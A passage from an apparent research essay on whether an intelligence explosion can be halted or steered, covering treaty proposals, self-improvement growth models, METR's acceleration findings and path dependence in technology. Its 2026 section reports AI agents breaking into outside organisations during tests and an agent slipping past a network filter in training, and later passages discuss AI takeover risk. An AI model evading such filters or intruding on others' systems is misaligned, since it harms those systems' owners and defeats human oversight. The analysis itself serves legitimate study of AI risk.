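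His proposal avoids the difficulty of getting many governments to cooperate indefinitely, since a machine would enforce the delay. But its designers would have to make a superhuman system reliable before the delay gave them more time to learn how. They would also have to decide who gives it orders and make sure it gives up its powers when the delay ends. An AI nanny that worked would prevent or postpone the explosion, but it would also settle many of the questions about control that the explosion would otherwise have settled.

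Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object to inferring a fixed future from history. They distinguish people who think AI is certain to transform society, such as Vinge, from people who think it is only likely to, such as Bostrom. They argue that even the weaker view requires believing that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that long-run historical patterns will continue, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. The stronger view requires certainty about all of these.

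They also criticise the sceptics, who fit curves of their own. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at about 72 percent, but in the United States it is now about 92 percent. A curve that fits past data well may still predict the future badly, whether it keeps rising or flattens out.

Fisher and Severini's most important claim is that belief in inevitability is self-reinforcing. If powerful companies and states are certain that somebody will build the technology, each has a reason to build it first, and together they may make it happen. This seems right, but they do not measure how much of the present race comes from such a belief. Companies might race just as hard because they expect profits, and a state has reason to race even if it only suspects that its rival will go ahead. The argument applies directly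 to Mechanize, which claims in its essay that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it, and ends the essay by advertising jobs for software engineers.

### The case for a halt

Some writers think that preventing an intelligence explosion, if possible, is the only sane policy. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that developers grow AI systems through training and do not really design them, so the systems acquire aims that nobody chose. They argue that a system far more capable than people, pursuing such aims, would take the resources people need to live, and that people could not stop it, whoever built it.

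In the race model's terms, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that $s$ is close to zero however careful the winner is. Winning is then worth nothing, and a government that agreed with them would have no reason to race. They want an international treaty that puts all large collections of AI chips under supervision. They suggest a very low threshold, perhaps eight of the best chips of 2024, and would also outlaw publishing research that makes AI more efficient. Under their proposal, states would have to be prepared to destroy a data centre that broke the rules.

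Such a strict treaty follows fairly naturally from the premise that one success anywhere kills everybody, because a ban that stops 95 percent of projects could still fail to prevent that. But states would have to share the premise to accept the restrictions, and a government that thinks it has a good chance of building a safe system will see a benefit in trying that Yudkowsky and Soares do not. The treaty also has to become stricter over time, because better algorithms let people do the same training with fewer chips. Yudkowsky and Soares propose limiting research to slow this down, but Bostrom's conjecture suggests that it would be hard to do so forever without restraining a great deal of other science.

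*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues for a similar policy on different grounds. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, is concerned about systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He thinks such systems would be uncontrollable, but that many of the dangers would remain even if they reliably did what their owners wanted. For example, a few companies could take over most economic activity, or a state might go to war to stop a rival from getting such a system.

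Aguirre proposes that developers measure and report the computing power they use, and that governments set hard limits on it for both training and running AI. Security features in chips could help enforce the limits. Developers of systems with the dangerous combination would be strictly liable for harm, even if they had not been careless, and would have to guarantee safety before building them. Because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware, he thinks governments could check compliance through the supply chain, which would make it hard for a secret project to get equipment.

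Aguirre wants companies to build powerful tools instead of autonomous replacements for people, but leaves open going further once the science and the institutions are ready. Barnett and colleagues think competition rules this out. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, they say, while a thousand autonomous robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They are probably right that autonomous systems would win in an open market. But Aguirre's limits are meant to change what the market allows, so the disagreement is over whether governments can agree on those limits and enforce them before the dangerous systems exist.

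### What happened in 2026

AI companies paused some of their work in 2026, which offers a small test of these arguments. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, the training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the pause lasted two weeks and covered work to prepare the latest models for release. OpenAI also says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

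Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It acted at about the same time as OpenAI but in response to its own incidents, so this is weak evidence that one company's restraint spreads to another.

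OpenAI's September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent got around a network filter during training and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It gave no restart date, saying only that it first needed to be confident in additional safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

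Rivals did not treat the pause as a signal to stop. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had already implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. Google's release shows that the paused company's customers had an alternative, though it doesn't prove that Google was still training its next model at full speed.

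These pauses are evidence against the simplest argument that an intelligence explosion is inevitable, which is that competition makes it impossible for anyone to stop. Two leading companies gave up training time in the middle of an intense race. But they did so after their own systems had broken into other people's computers, when continuing would have exposed them to lawsuits and new rules. Pausing for weeks after an accident also requires giving up much less than a halt, which would have to last years.

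In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Outside evaluation was easy to copy because it is a fairly small burden on a competitor, but neither company promised to slow down alone.

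On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, NDTV Profit reported. None of those measures limits how fast a company may advance, and Trump said the same day that he would never "stifle" AI. The accord could still make a later agreement easier, since auditors already inside the companies could check whether a pause was real. But the race model suggests that hostile rivals may take larger risks if audits show them how close they are to each other.

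In November Paul Christiano gave three lectures on the risk of AI systems taking control from people. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency, but he was speaking only for himself. Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover is roughly even if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the actual chance is much lower because they won't go quite that fast, but he thinks the risk is exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He says no model or set of past cases supports a precise number.

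Christiano thinks the industry should probably slow down now, until it has the security, governance and risk management it would need to slow down later, when it matters most. He also warns that shutting AI down would be harder than it sounds once systems were trying to gain control. If he is right, waiting for clear proof that an intelligence explosion has begun would be a poor plan, because by then people might be unable to stop it.

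### "No single actor" and "no one"

There is fairly good evidence that no single actor can stop an intelligence explosion. Simultaneous discovery suggests that someone else will usually find what one inventor leaves alone, and in September Google announced its new model while OpenAI was not making progress. But a company with a long lead could delay an intelligence explosion considerably, and a government that controlled a vital part of the chip supply could do more than any company.

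The claim that no one can stop an intelligence explosion, even many governments acting together, has much less support. Nobody has tried an enforced international halt, so there is no failed attempt to cite as evidence. Societies have declined to pursue other technologies, which offers some encouragement, but none of those cases is a close precedent. Bostrom's conjecture, if true, makes permanent prevention unlikely while science continues, but it is compatible with a delay of any length. On present evidence, a coordinated delay looks possible but politically difficult, and the events of 2026 do not show that governments are close to agreeing on one.

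The case for nudging depends only on the weaker claim. A researcher who cannot prevent an explosion alone, and cannot count on governments to do it, has a reason to care about how it would go. Mechanize's version of the stronger claim would defeat the case, because if people will develop roughly the same technologies in the same order and in the same way whatever they choose, no nudge can change the direction. Bostrom's version is more compatible with Vinge's view, because it fixes only which capabilities people eventually obtain and leaves their order and use open.

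A delay would also give researchers more time to make early choices and test them, so advocates of nudging have to be careful about how they argue for it. If they persuade governments that an explosion is certain, and Fisher and Severini are right about the effects of that belief, they may make a delay less likely.

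## How much do small early differences change the course of self-improvement?

A small early difference can matter only if something later magnifies it. Self-improvement seems like a process that could do this, because it builds on its own output and can turn a slight difference into a huge one. Small differences do grow this way in models of an intelligence explosion, but they are mostly differences in speed.

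### Where the returns parameter comes from

In the standard model, capability $A$ grows at a rate $kA^r$, which leaves open why the returns parameter $r$ should have one value and not another. Ord derives it from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is a constant for how productive each one is. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if $\lambda = 1$, but raises it by only about 41 percent if $\lambda = 0.5$, because some of them repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating. The exponent $\beta$, which is greater than 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the field advances.

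With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in this model is slower than exponential. That can change if AI systems do the research. Suppose an AI system can do a researcher's job, and let $A$ measure how efficiently it uses computing power. A company with an amount $C$ of computing power then has $L = CA$ researchers, since doubling the efficiency lets it run twice as many. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

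$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If $C$ barely changes while software improves, $\delta C^{\lambda}$ acts as the constant $k$, and $r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. So $r$ is greater than 1 exactly when $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, which is when the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of the ideas.

This derivation does not require measuring intelligence, because it assumes that the AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion. He treats it as a rough lower bound, because a company could also use its AI researchers to make better ones.

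### What a difference of 0.1 does

Take $A = 1$ at the start and $k = 1$ a year. The equation then gives these levels of capability:

| Time | $r = 0.9$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 1.1$ | $r = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 3 years | 14 | 20 | 35 | 98 |
| 5 years | 58 | 148 | 1,024 | infinite |

Changing $r$ from 0.9 to 1.1 makes capability almost 18 times as high after five years. At $r = 1.1$, capability also becomes infinite in year 10. But after the first year, the highest of the four figures is only about 18 percent above the lowest, so an observer with a rough measure of capability could not tell them apart.

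A head start in capability can grow or shrink, depending on $r$. Suppose one company starts with a capability of 1.1 and its rival with 1, and neither copies the other. The rival follows the same curve about five weeks later, so the leader stays about five weeks ahead throughout. After five years, the leader's capability is still 10 percent higher if $r = 1$, but the lead shrinks to about 7 percent if $r = 0.9$ and grows to about 21 percent if $r = 1.1$. For this reason, Ord warns that an explosion could widen the gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything.

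That affects who controls the resulting systems, which is part of an explosion's direction. But in the model, whoever is ahead gets the same advantage, whether or not they are careful.

### Why improvement in steps matters

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but real systems improve in steps, because an AI system can't help build a better successor until its own training is finished. Ord calls the length of each step the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity.

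If every turn of self-improvement takes the same time, capability can't reach infinity by any particular date, however large the improvements are, because only finitely many turns fit in before that date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the turns get shorter but their length never falls below some minimum above zero.

Infinite growth in a finite time therefore requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. Generations of one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on shrink too slowly, because their total has no upper limit. Generations that each take half as long as the last shrink fast enough. The improvements can then be small. Adding one unit of capability per generation would be enough, as long as nothing stops capability from rising.

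Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, an AI pioneer who modelled such growth in 1985. In the example, AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. If their capability also doubles at each step, it reaches infinity after four years, the sum of all those periods.

Now suppose that no step can take less than three months. The first five steps take two years, one year, six months, three months and three months. At the end of year 4, capability is 32 times its starting level, and it then grows 16-fold a year. If the minimum is six months instead, there is time for only four steps, so capability at the end of year 4 is 16 times its starting level and then grows fourfold a year. The gap between the two cases grows from a factor of 2 at the end of year 4 to a factor of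 32 at the end of year 6.

Although Ord does not say so, it follows that a compulsory review period would act as such a floor if no new system could join the research until its review was over. But the review would have to cover every important way of improving AI. Ord points out that redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, while better training methods take months and a new way of making chips takes decades. A rule that covered only new models would not slow software redesign, the fastest of these loops, though Ord expects it to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

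A minimum time per turn also does not limit how much capability each turn adds. If each turn added the square of current capability, a system that starts with a capability of 1 would go to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806, even if every turn took a full year. Ord thinks an explosion is more likely to follow a path like this than one that reaches infinity.

Ord describes how such an explosion might go if each turn raises capability by a constant proportion. At first people do the research and growth is exponential. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and growth speeds up. When the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster, until capability nears some ceiling and levels off. Ord doesn't think any of this makes the process safe. If AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, the world would still get a decade of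 progress every year.

### Estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected evidence on returns to software research in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, which is $\lambda/\beta$ in the notation above. They also call this ratio $r$. It is different from the exponent $r$ used above, but both pass 1 at the same point.

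Their best evidence came from computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, where the ratio was about 1.4. They concluded that the feedback loop could plausibly overcome diminishing returns. They also considered two likely obstacles, the months needed to train a new model and the cost of running experiments, and thought AI researchers might find ways around both. Ord notes that they still expect training time to eventually reach a minimum.

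The range of plausible values is very wide. In a companion paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used ratios from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If $\lambda = 0.6$ in the growth equation, a ratio of 1.2 gives $r = 1.1$, but the ends of the range give 0.1 and about 1.4. Growth would be barely faster than linear at the low end, while at the high end it would reach infinity in less than three years in the worked example.

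More data would narrow this range only so far. Historical data come from fields where people did the research, usually with a growing supply of computing power, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from the people. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek's *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) also takes $A$ to be computational efficiency, as in the derivation above. Even a perfect estimate of $r$ in that model would capture only growth in the number of AI researchers, not changes in their ability.

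In the standard equation $r$ is constant, so you can measure it today to predict what will happen later. Ord's results show that without that assumption, returns over a limited period can't settle whether growth will explode, because the outcome depends on the relationship between capability and progress at all higher levels of capability. Even monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and then 30 percent would not show that capability was heading for infinity. Ord would still count high returns as some evidence for an explosion, and would also look at how the returns are changing and how far the generation time can fall.

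### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's description of what they saw: test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews.

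METR estimated that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from an index that combines many test results and is modelled on one by the research group Epoch AI. METR also considered the other evidence and judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

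Unreleased models affect the result. Anthropic published an earlier estimate of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5, but that estimate did not include the newest unreleased models. Thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the general rate.

METR attributed about 80 percent of the present speed-up to AI, as Infobae reports, though with great uncertainty. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased the computing power used for training faster than before, but it thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff said AI helped mainly as an assistant and made few contributions entirely on its own.

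The staff's own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, The Indian Express reports. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not necessarily speed up the company by the same amount. If the figure of 12 were right, and the company's progress only doubled as a result, $\lambda$ would be about 0.28. That would make an explosion less likely, because $r$ would exceed 1 only if $\beta$ were below about 0.28.

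METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that was likely to stop progress within the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times as new information came in.

According to thezvi, Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check the finding that matters most for forecasting further acceleration. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. It also said that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the hidden evidence, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter.

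There are some reasons to trust METR anyway. It takes no payment from the companies for its evaluations, and it has criticised Anthropic before. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case about automated research, partly because it relied on a small, badly framed staff survey. In November METR said that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But the companies choose their own evaluators, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts see this as a threat to independence.

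The index could mislead in either direction. METR noted that it measures easily checked tasks and so may exaggerate overall AI progress. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison. But the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up the work further.

Thezvi was less surprised by the result than many others. He reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Thezvi thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, narrowly defined as involving no people, less than a year away. The failed predictions are a good reason to take fast scenarios seriously, but they don't make the next extrapolation trustworthy.

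### Other measures of acceleration

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much faster research must have become for this to happen. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and found that a researcher's total output more than doubled in every model he tried. He said that this was his own opinion, that others at METR disagreed, and that no one else had checked the math.

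Suppose, as an extreme case, that a researcher used to spend half the day writing code, and that every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. If coding now takes no time, the researcher can spend the whole day on the other work and finish twice as many projects, which means twice as much code. An eightfold increase is impossible on these assumptions, so either researchers now write more code for each idea, or coding was more than half of the job, or much of the new code is less valuable. One reader of Kwa's post described writing more code for each idea. He could test many more product ideas than before, but good ones turned up about as often as they used to.

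Broader self-reports also suggest a gain, but a smaller one than at Anthropic. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI made their work roughly 2 times as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. They reported a threefold gain in speed, which shows why speed is a poor measure of value.

Acceleration alone doesn't show that AI is improving itself, because a new method can speed up progress without making the next one any easier to find. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

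The doubling at Anthropic can't be converted into a value of $r$, for much the same reason. Suppose that AI caused all of it, that $k$ stayed constant, and that Anthropic's index is the logarithm of $A$, so that its slope gives the growth rate of $A$. In the standard model, that growth rate is $kA^{r-1}$. If the growth rate doubled while $A$ rose tenfold, $r$ would be about 1.3, but if $A$ rose a thousandfold, $r$ would be about 1.1. Nobody knows which is closer, because the index doesn't measure how many times more capable one system is than another. And if most of the doubling came from handing human tasks to AI for the first time, the acceleration might stop once no tasks were left to hand over.

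### Reasons to doubt an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad gives the most systematic case against an explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence would be so unlike ordinary progress that the claim it will happen needs very strong evidence, which its supporters haven't supplied. A year of faster progress at one company isn't strong enough. Long periods of acceleration do have a precedent, though. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the growth rates of population and the economy had risen substantially over the past million years.

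Thorstad also relies on evidence that ideas get harder to find. The density of computer chips doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s keeping that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI follows the same pattern, each improvement will need more work than the last.

However, the same example can also support the case for an explosion. In roughly forty years chip density doubled about 20 times, while research effort doubled only a little more than four times. That makes $\lambda/\beta$ almost 5, well above the threshold. Ideas did get harder to find, but a workforce that doubled every time chip density did would have grown much faster than the difficulty. This comparison makes an explosion look more likely than it should, since chip companies also spent more and more on factories and equipment, and software researchers may face returns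 that diminish faster. But it shows that rising difficulty doesn't by itself rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how fast the difficulty rises.

Thorstad also objects that exponentially more computing power has produced only roughly linear improvement in chess, Go and weather forecasting. Ord's discussion of chess suggests a partial reply. Chess ratings are logarithms of a player's strength, so a steady rise in rating means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Whether progress looks linear or exponential therefore depends on the scale. This doesn't refute Thorstad, because it is no clearer why the exponential scale should be the right one. An explosion depends on how much better each system is at improving AI, and neither a chess rating nor the error in a weather forecast measures that.

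Bottlenecks are a more serious objection, which many economists share. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue that whatever is essential but hard to improve can limit growth, however much everything else improves. If AI can't speed up an essential tenth of the work of research, research can never become more than ten times as fast. The slow part might be running experiments, waiting for chips, or deciding which results to believe.

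Supporters of the explosion hypothesis can reply that researchers would find ways to use less of whatever is scarce, for example by testing ideas on smaller models. How well this works is an empirical question, and it was the subject of METR's redacted analysis. A bottleneck also sets a limit, but that limit may not be low. Ord considers a tenfold speed-up dangerous even without an explosion in the mathematical sense.

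The technologist and writer Ramez Naam compares AI self-improvement to computer design in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014). Companies such as Intel have used computers and thousands of engineers to design better computers for decades, and progress has been steady. Each improvement helped with the next, but the next was also harder. If designing a mind twice as intelligent takes more than twice as much thought, each doubling will take longer than the one before. In terms of the growth equation, Naam expects $r$ to be below 1.

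Intel's engineers were people, and a faster chip didn't create more of them, whereas an intelligence explosion requires machines to do the engineering too. This makes Intel a weak precedent for full automation, but a fairly good one for the present, when AI mostly assists human researchers. Naam later interpreted the results on tasks from OpenAI's research as flat in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). But OpenAI's estimate of its agents' success on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, which is evidence against that interpretation.

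Together, these objections make it hard to be confident that $r$ is above 1 or would stay there for long, though none of them shows that an explosion is impossible.

### Speed and direction

For Vinge's view, the important feature of these models is that they leave out what the systems value and whom they obey. The growth equation contains only capability, time and a few constants, so two companies with the same values of $k$ and $r$ would follow the same curve, even if one company's systems did what people want and the other's secretly pursued their own aims. A small change in $r$ would greatly change the speed of either explosion, but not whose aims the systems pursue.

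Speed can still affect direction indirectly. Ord points out that an intelligence explosion would probably speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond. People would then have less time to notice that something had gone wrong.

Ord's paper also hints at two ways early technical choices might affect where an explosion ends up. A system built on neural networks might level off far below what other algorithms could achieve with the same computers, so explosions that started from different methods could end at different levels. And a method that relies on automatic checks might produce systems that excel at tasks a machine can verify but are no better than people at other tasks. Both possibilities concern what the systems can do, not whether a difference in their values would last.

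Even someone who only wanted to change the speed of self-improvement would have trouble using the model's sensitivity to $r$. In the worked example, values of $r$ from 0.9 to 1.1 give anything from a 58-fold to a 1,024-fold rise in capability over five years, and published estimates of $r$ are much less precise than that. A laboratory that lowered $r$ by 0.1 could not tell whether it had prevented runaway growth, delayed it, or slowed a process that was never going to run away.

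## When do early choices last, and when do their effects fade?

The growth equation has no term for what AI systems value or who controls them, so it can't show whether an early difference in either would survive an intelligence explosion. Economists have studied a similar problem with ordinary technologies since the 1980s. They call a process path dependent if its outcome depends on its early steps and not only on its underlying conditions. The effects of some early choices have lasted more than a century, while the effects of others have disappeared almost completely.

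### Increasing returns

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) considered technologies that become more attractive as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns. He found that an inferior technology can win even if every buyer chooses sensibly, and that knowing all about supply and demand isn't enough to predict the winner. Small accidents don't always average out over time, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may fail to dislodge the winner.

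A simple example of this is an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of red balls gradually settles at a level that differs from run to run, with every level from 0 to 100 percent equally likely.

If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and the expected final share of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. To see why it stays there, suppose $R$ of the $N$ balls are red. The expected share after the next draw is

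$$\frac{R}{N}\cdot\frac{R+1}{N+1}+\frac{N-R}{N}\cdot\frac{R}{N+1}=\frac{R}{N}$$

On average the next draw leaves the share where it was, so nothing tends to undo the effect of the first one.

If the urn instead starts with 50 balls of each colour, a red first draw raises red's expected final share only to 51/101, or about 50.5 percent. The chance that red ends up with a majority rises from 50 to about 54 percent, compared with 75 percent in the small urn. Whether a choice counts as early therefore depends on how much other people have already committed, not on the date.

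If you instead return each ball with one of the other colour, the share of red moves back towards one half from any start, and the first draw has no lasting effect. Stronger feedback has the opposite result. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) describes how it can tip a market completely to one technology. Two equally common kinds of buyer arrive in random order. One kind prefers technology A and the other prefers B, but both also benefit more from a technology the more people have already bought it.

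Say the preference is worth 10 and each previous buyer adds 1. Once A is 11 buyers ahead, even people who prefer B will choose A, and A gets every later sale. If the first buyer chooses A, the chance that A wins rises only from 50 to about 55 percent. But reversing the outcome soon becomes expensive. When A is 11 buyers ahead, a subsidy of a little over 1 would persuade the next person who prefers B to buy it, but when A is 100 ahead, it would take more than 90.

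### When technologies behave this way

Technologies behave like the urn only if each adoption makes the next one more likely. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.Net, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge is more valuable to a railway if more connecting railways use it. Experience can have a similar effect, because engineers learn to build a popular design more cheaply. The alternatives also have to be close enough in quality for a small lead to outweigh the difference, and switching has to be costly or hard to organise.

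An unusual early choice is more likely to last when it doesn't have to work with what everyone else chose. In the 1830s the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel chose a gauge of just over seven feet for Britain's Great Western Railway. Its trains had to connect with many lines that used the narrower standard gauge, so the company converted its track, finishing in 1892. Spain and Russia also chose wider gauges than most of Europe, and most of their track still has them. They had fewer connections to foreign railways, so the difference caused them fewer problems.

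Companies also know about increasing returns. Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* quotes Eric Schmidt, who was chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, as saying that Sun launched the programming language Java based on Arthur's ideas. A company that expects an early lead to last has reason to spend heavily to get one. The winner then depends less on accidents and more on money, which makes it harder to influence a new technology with a small nudge.

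### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known example of path dependence, the QWERTY keyboard, is disputed. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that the 1870s layout survived because typists learned it, employers bought the machines that typists knew, and new typists then had reason to learn the same layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy tests in which faster typing on Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

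Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the Navy tests were badly designed and that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. They preferred Earle Strong's 1956 study for the US government, in which typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to match their old QWERTY speed on Dvorak's keyboard. After that, they improved more slowly than a group who practised on QWERTY.

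IIASA, the Austrian research institute that published Arthur's 1983 paper, still presents QWERTY as an inefficient winner, along with the VHS videotape format, which beat the technically better Betamax. Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the VHS example, because early VHS tapes were long enough to record a film, unlike early Betamax tapes. Their argument about efficiency is more convincing, because the Navy tests are poor evidence that typists lost much by staying with QWERTY.

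Vinge's view doesn't depend much on whether QWERTY is inefficient, though. Both sides accept that the layout has lasted about 150 years. French and German typewriter makers settled on slightly different layouts, which are still standard there. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, such differences lasted partly because they had so little effect on typing speed. A layout that doubled typing speed would probably have replaced all these layouts. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to influence what AI systems value, as long as the better values don't make a system noticeably less useful.

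### Reactors and computer chips

Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) describes a case closer to that of AI, because a few people made the early decisions. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the core and slows the neutrons. The US Navy, under Hyman Rickover, developed this design for submarines, which needed a compact reactor. When the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly in the 1950s, engineers already had experience with light water. With government support, manufacturers then built more of these reactors and learned from them. France had developed its own gas-cooled reactors but switched to light water at the end of the 1960s.

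Cowan argued that another design might have been better in the long run. This is hard to test because the other designs never got as much funding or operating experience. Canada kept its heavy-water reactors, so the American choice did not determine what every country built. A navy and a government also backed the light-water design, so the early push behind it was large. The case is therefore stronger evidence that a decision made for one purpose can persist in another than that a single researcher can make this happen.

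In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that an idea in AI can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't the best idea. Researchers had most of the basic methods for neural networks by the 1980s, but the computers of the time were poorly suited to running them. Graphics chips, which companies had developed mainly for video games, turned out to be good at the necessary calculations, and neural networks became dominant after 2012. Companies now design chips for neural networks, so an approach that needs a different kind of chip starts at a large disadvantage.

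This is an example from AI research of the kind of feedback Arthur described. But unsuitable hardware only delayed neural networks, which suggests that a good idea can recover from a bad start. Hooker's case may make recovery look more common than it is, since nobody can count the good ideas that never returned. It also concerns researchers' choice of methods, and the same method can produce systems with different values, so the persistence of neural networks doesn't tell us whether a difference in values would persist.

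### How effects disappear

Competition can remove an early difference by favouring the same design whatever the starting point. Dolphins and ichthyosaurs, an extinct group of marine reptiles, descended from very different land animals but evolved a similar shape because it moves efficiently through water. Vinge expected competition to remove safety rules in the same way, even those adopted early.

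Other people may also make the same discovery independently, as Hall and Héroult did with aluminium smelting. Or something unrelated may cancel the effect, such as a war, a new law or a completely different approach to AI.

*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, models how later events make an action's effects fade. Longtermism is the view that what people should do depends mainly on the effects on the far future. Tarsney considers an attempt to put the world into some better state, such as having a fairer constitution. Some events take the world out of that state, as when a later government repeals the constitution. Others would have produced the same state anyway, as when a later government would have introduced the same constitution. After either kind of event, the original action no longer makes a difference to the state of the world.

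If these events happen at a constant average rate $h$ per year, the chance that the effect survives for $t$ years is $e^{-ht}$. Its half-life, the time it has a 50% chance of surviving, is $\ln 2/h$, or about $0.69/h$.

| Cancelling events per year | Half-life | Chance of surviving 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 years | 37% | 0.005% | almost 0% |
| 1% | 69 years | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
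| 0.1% | 693 years | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

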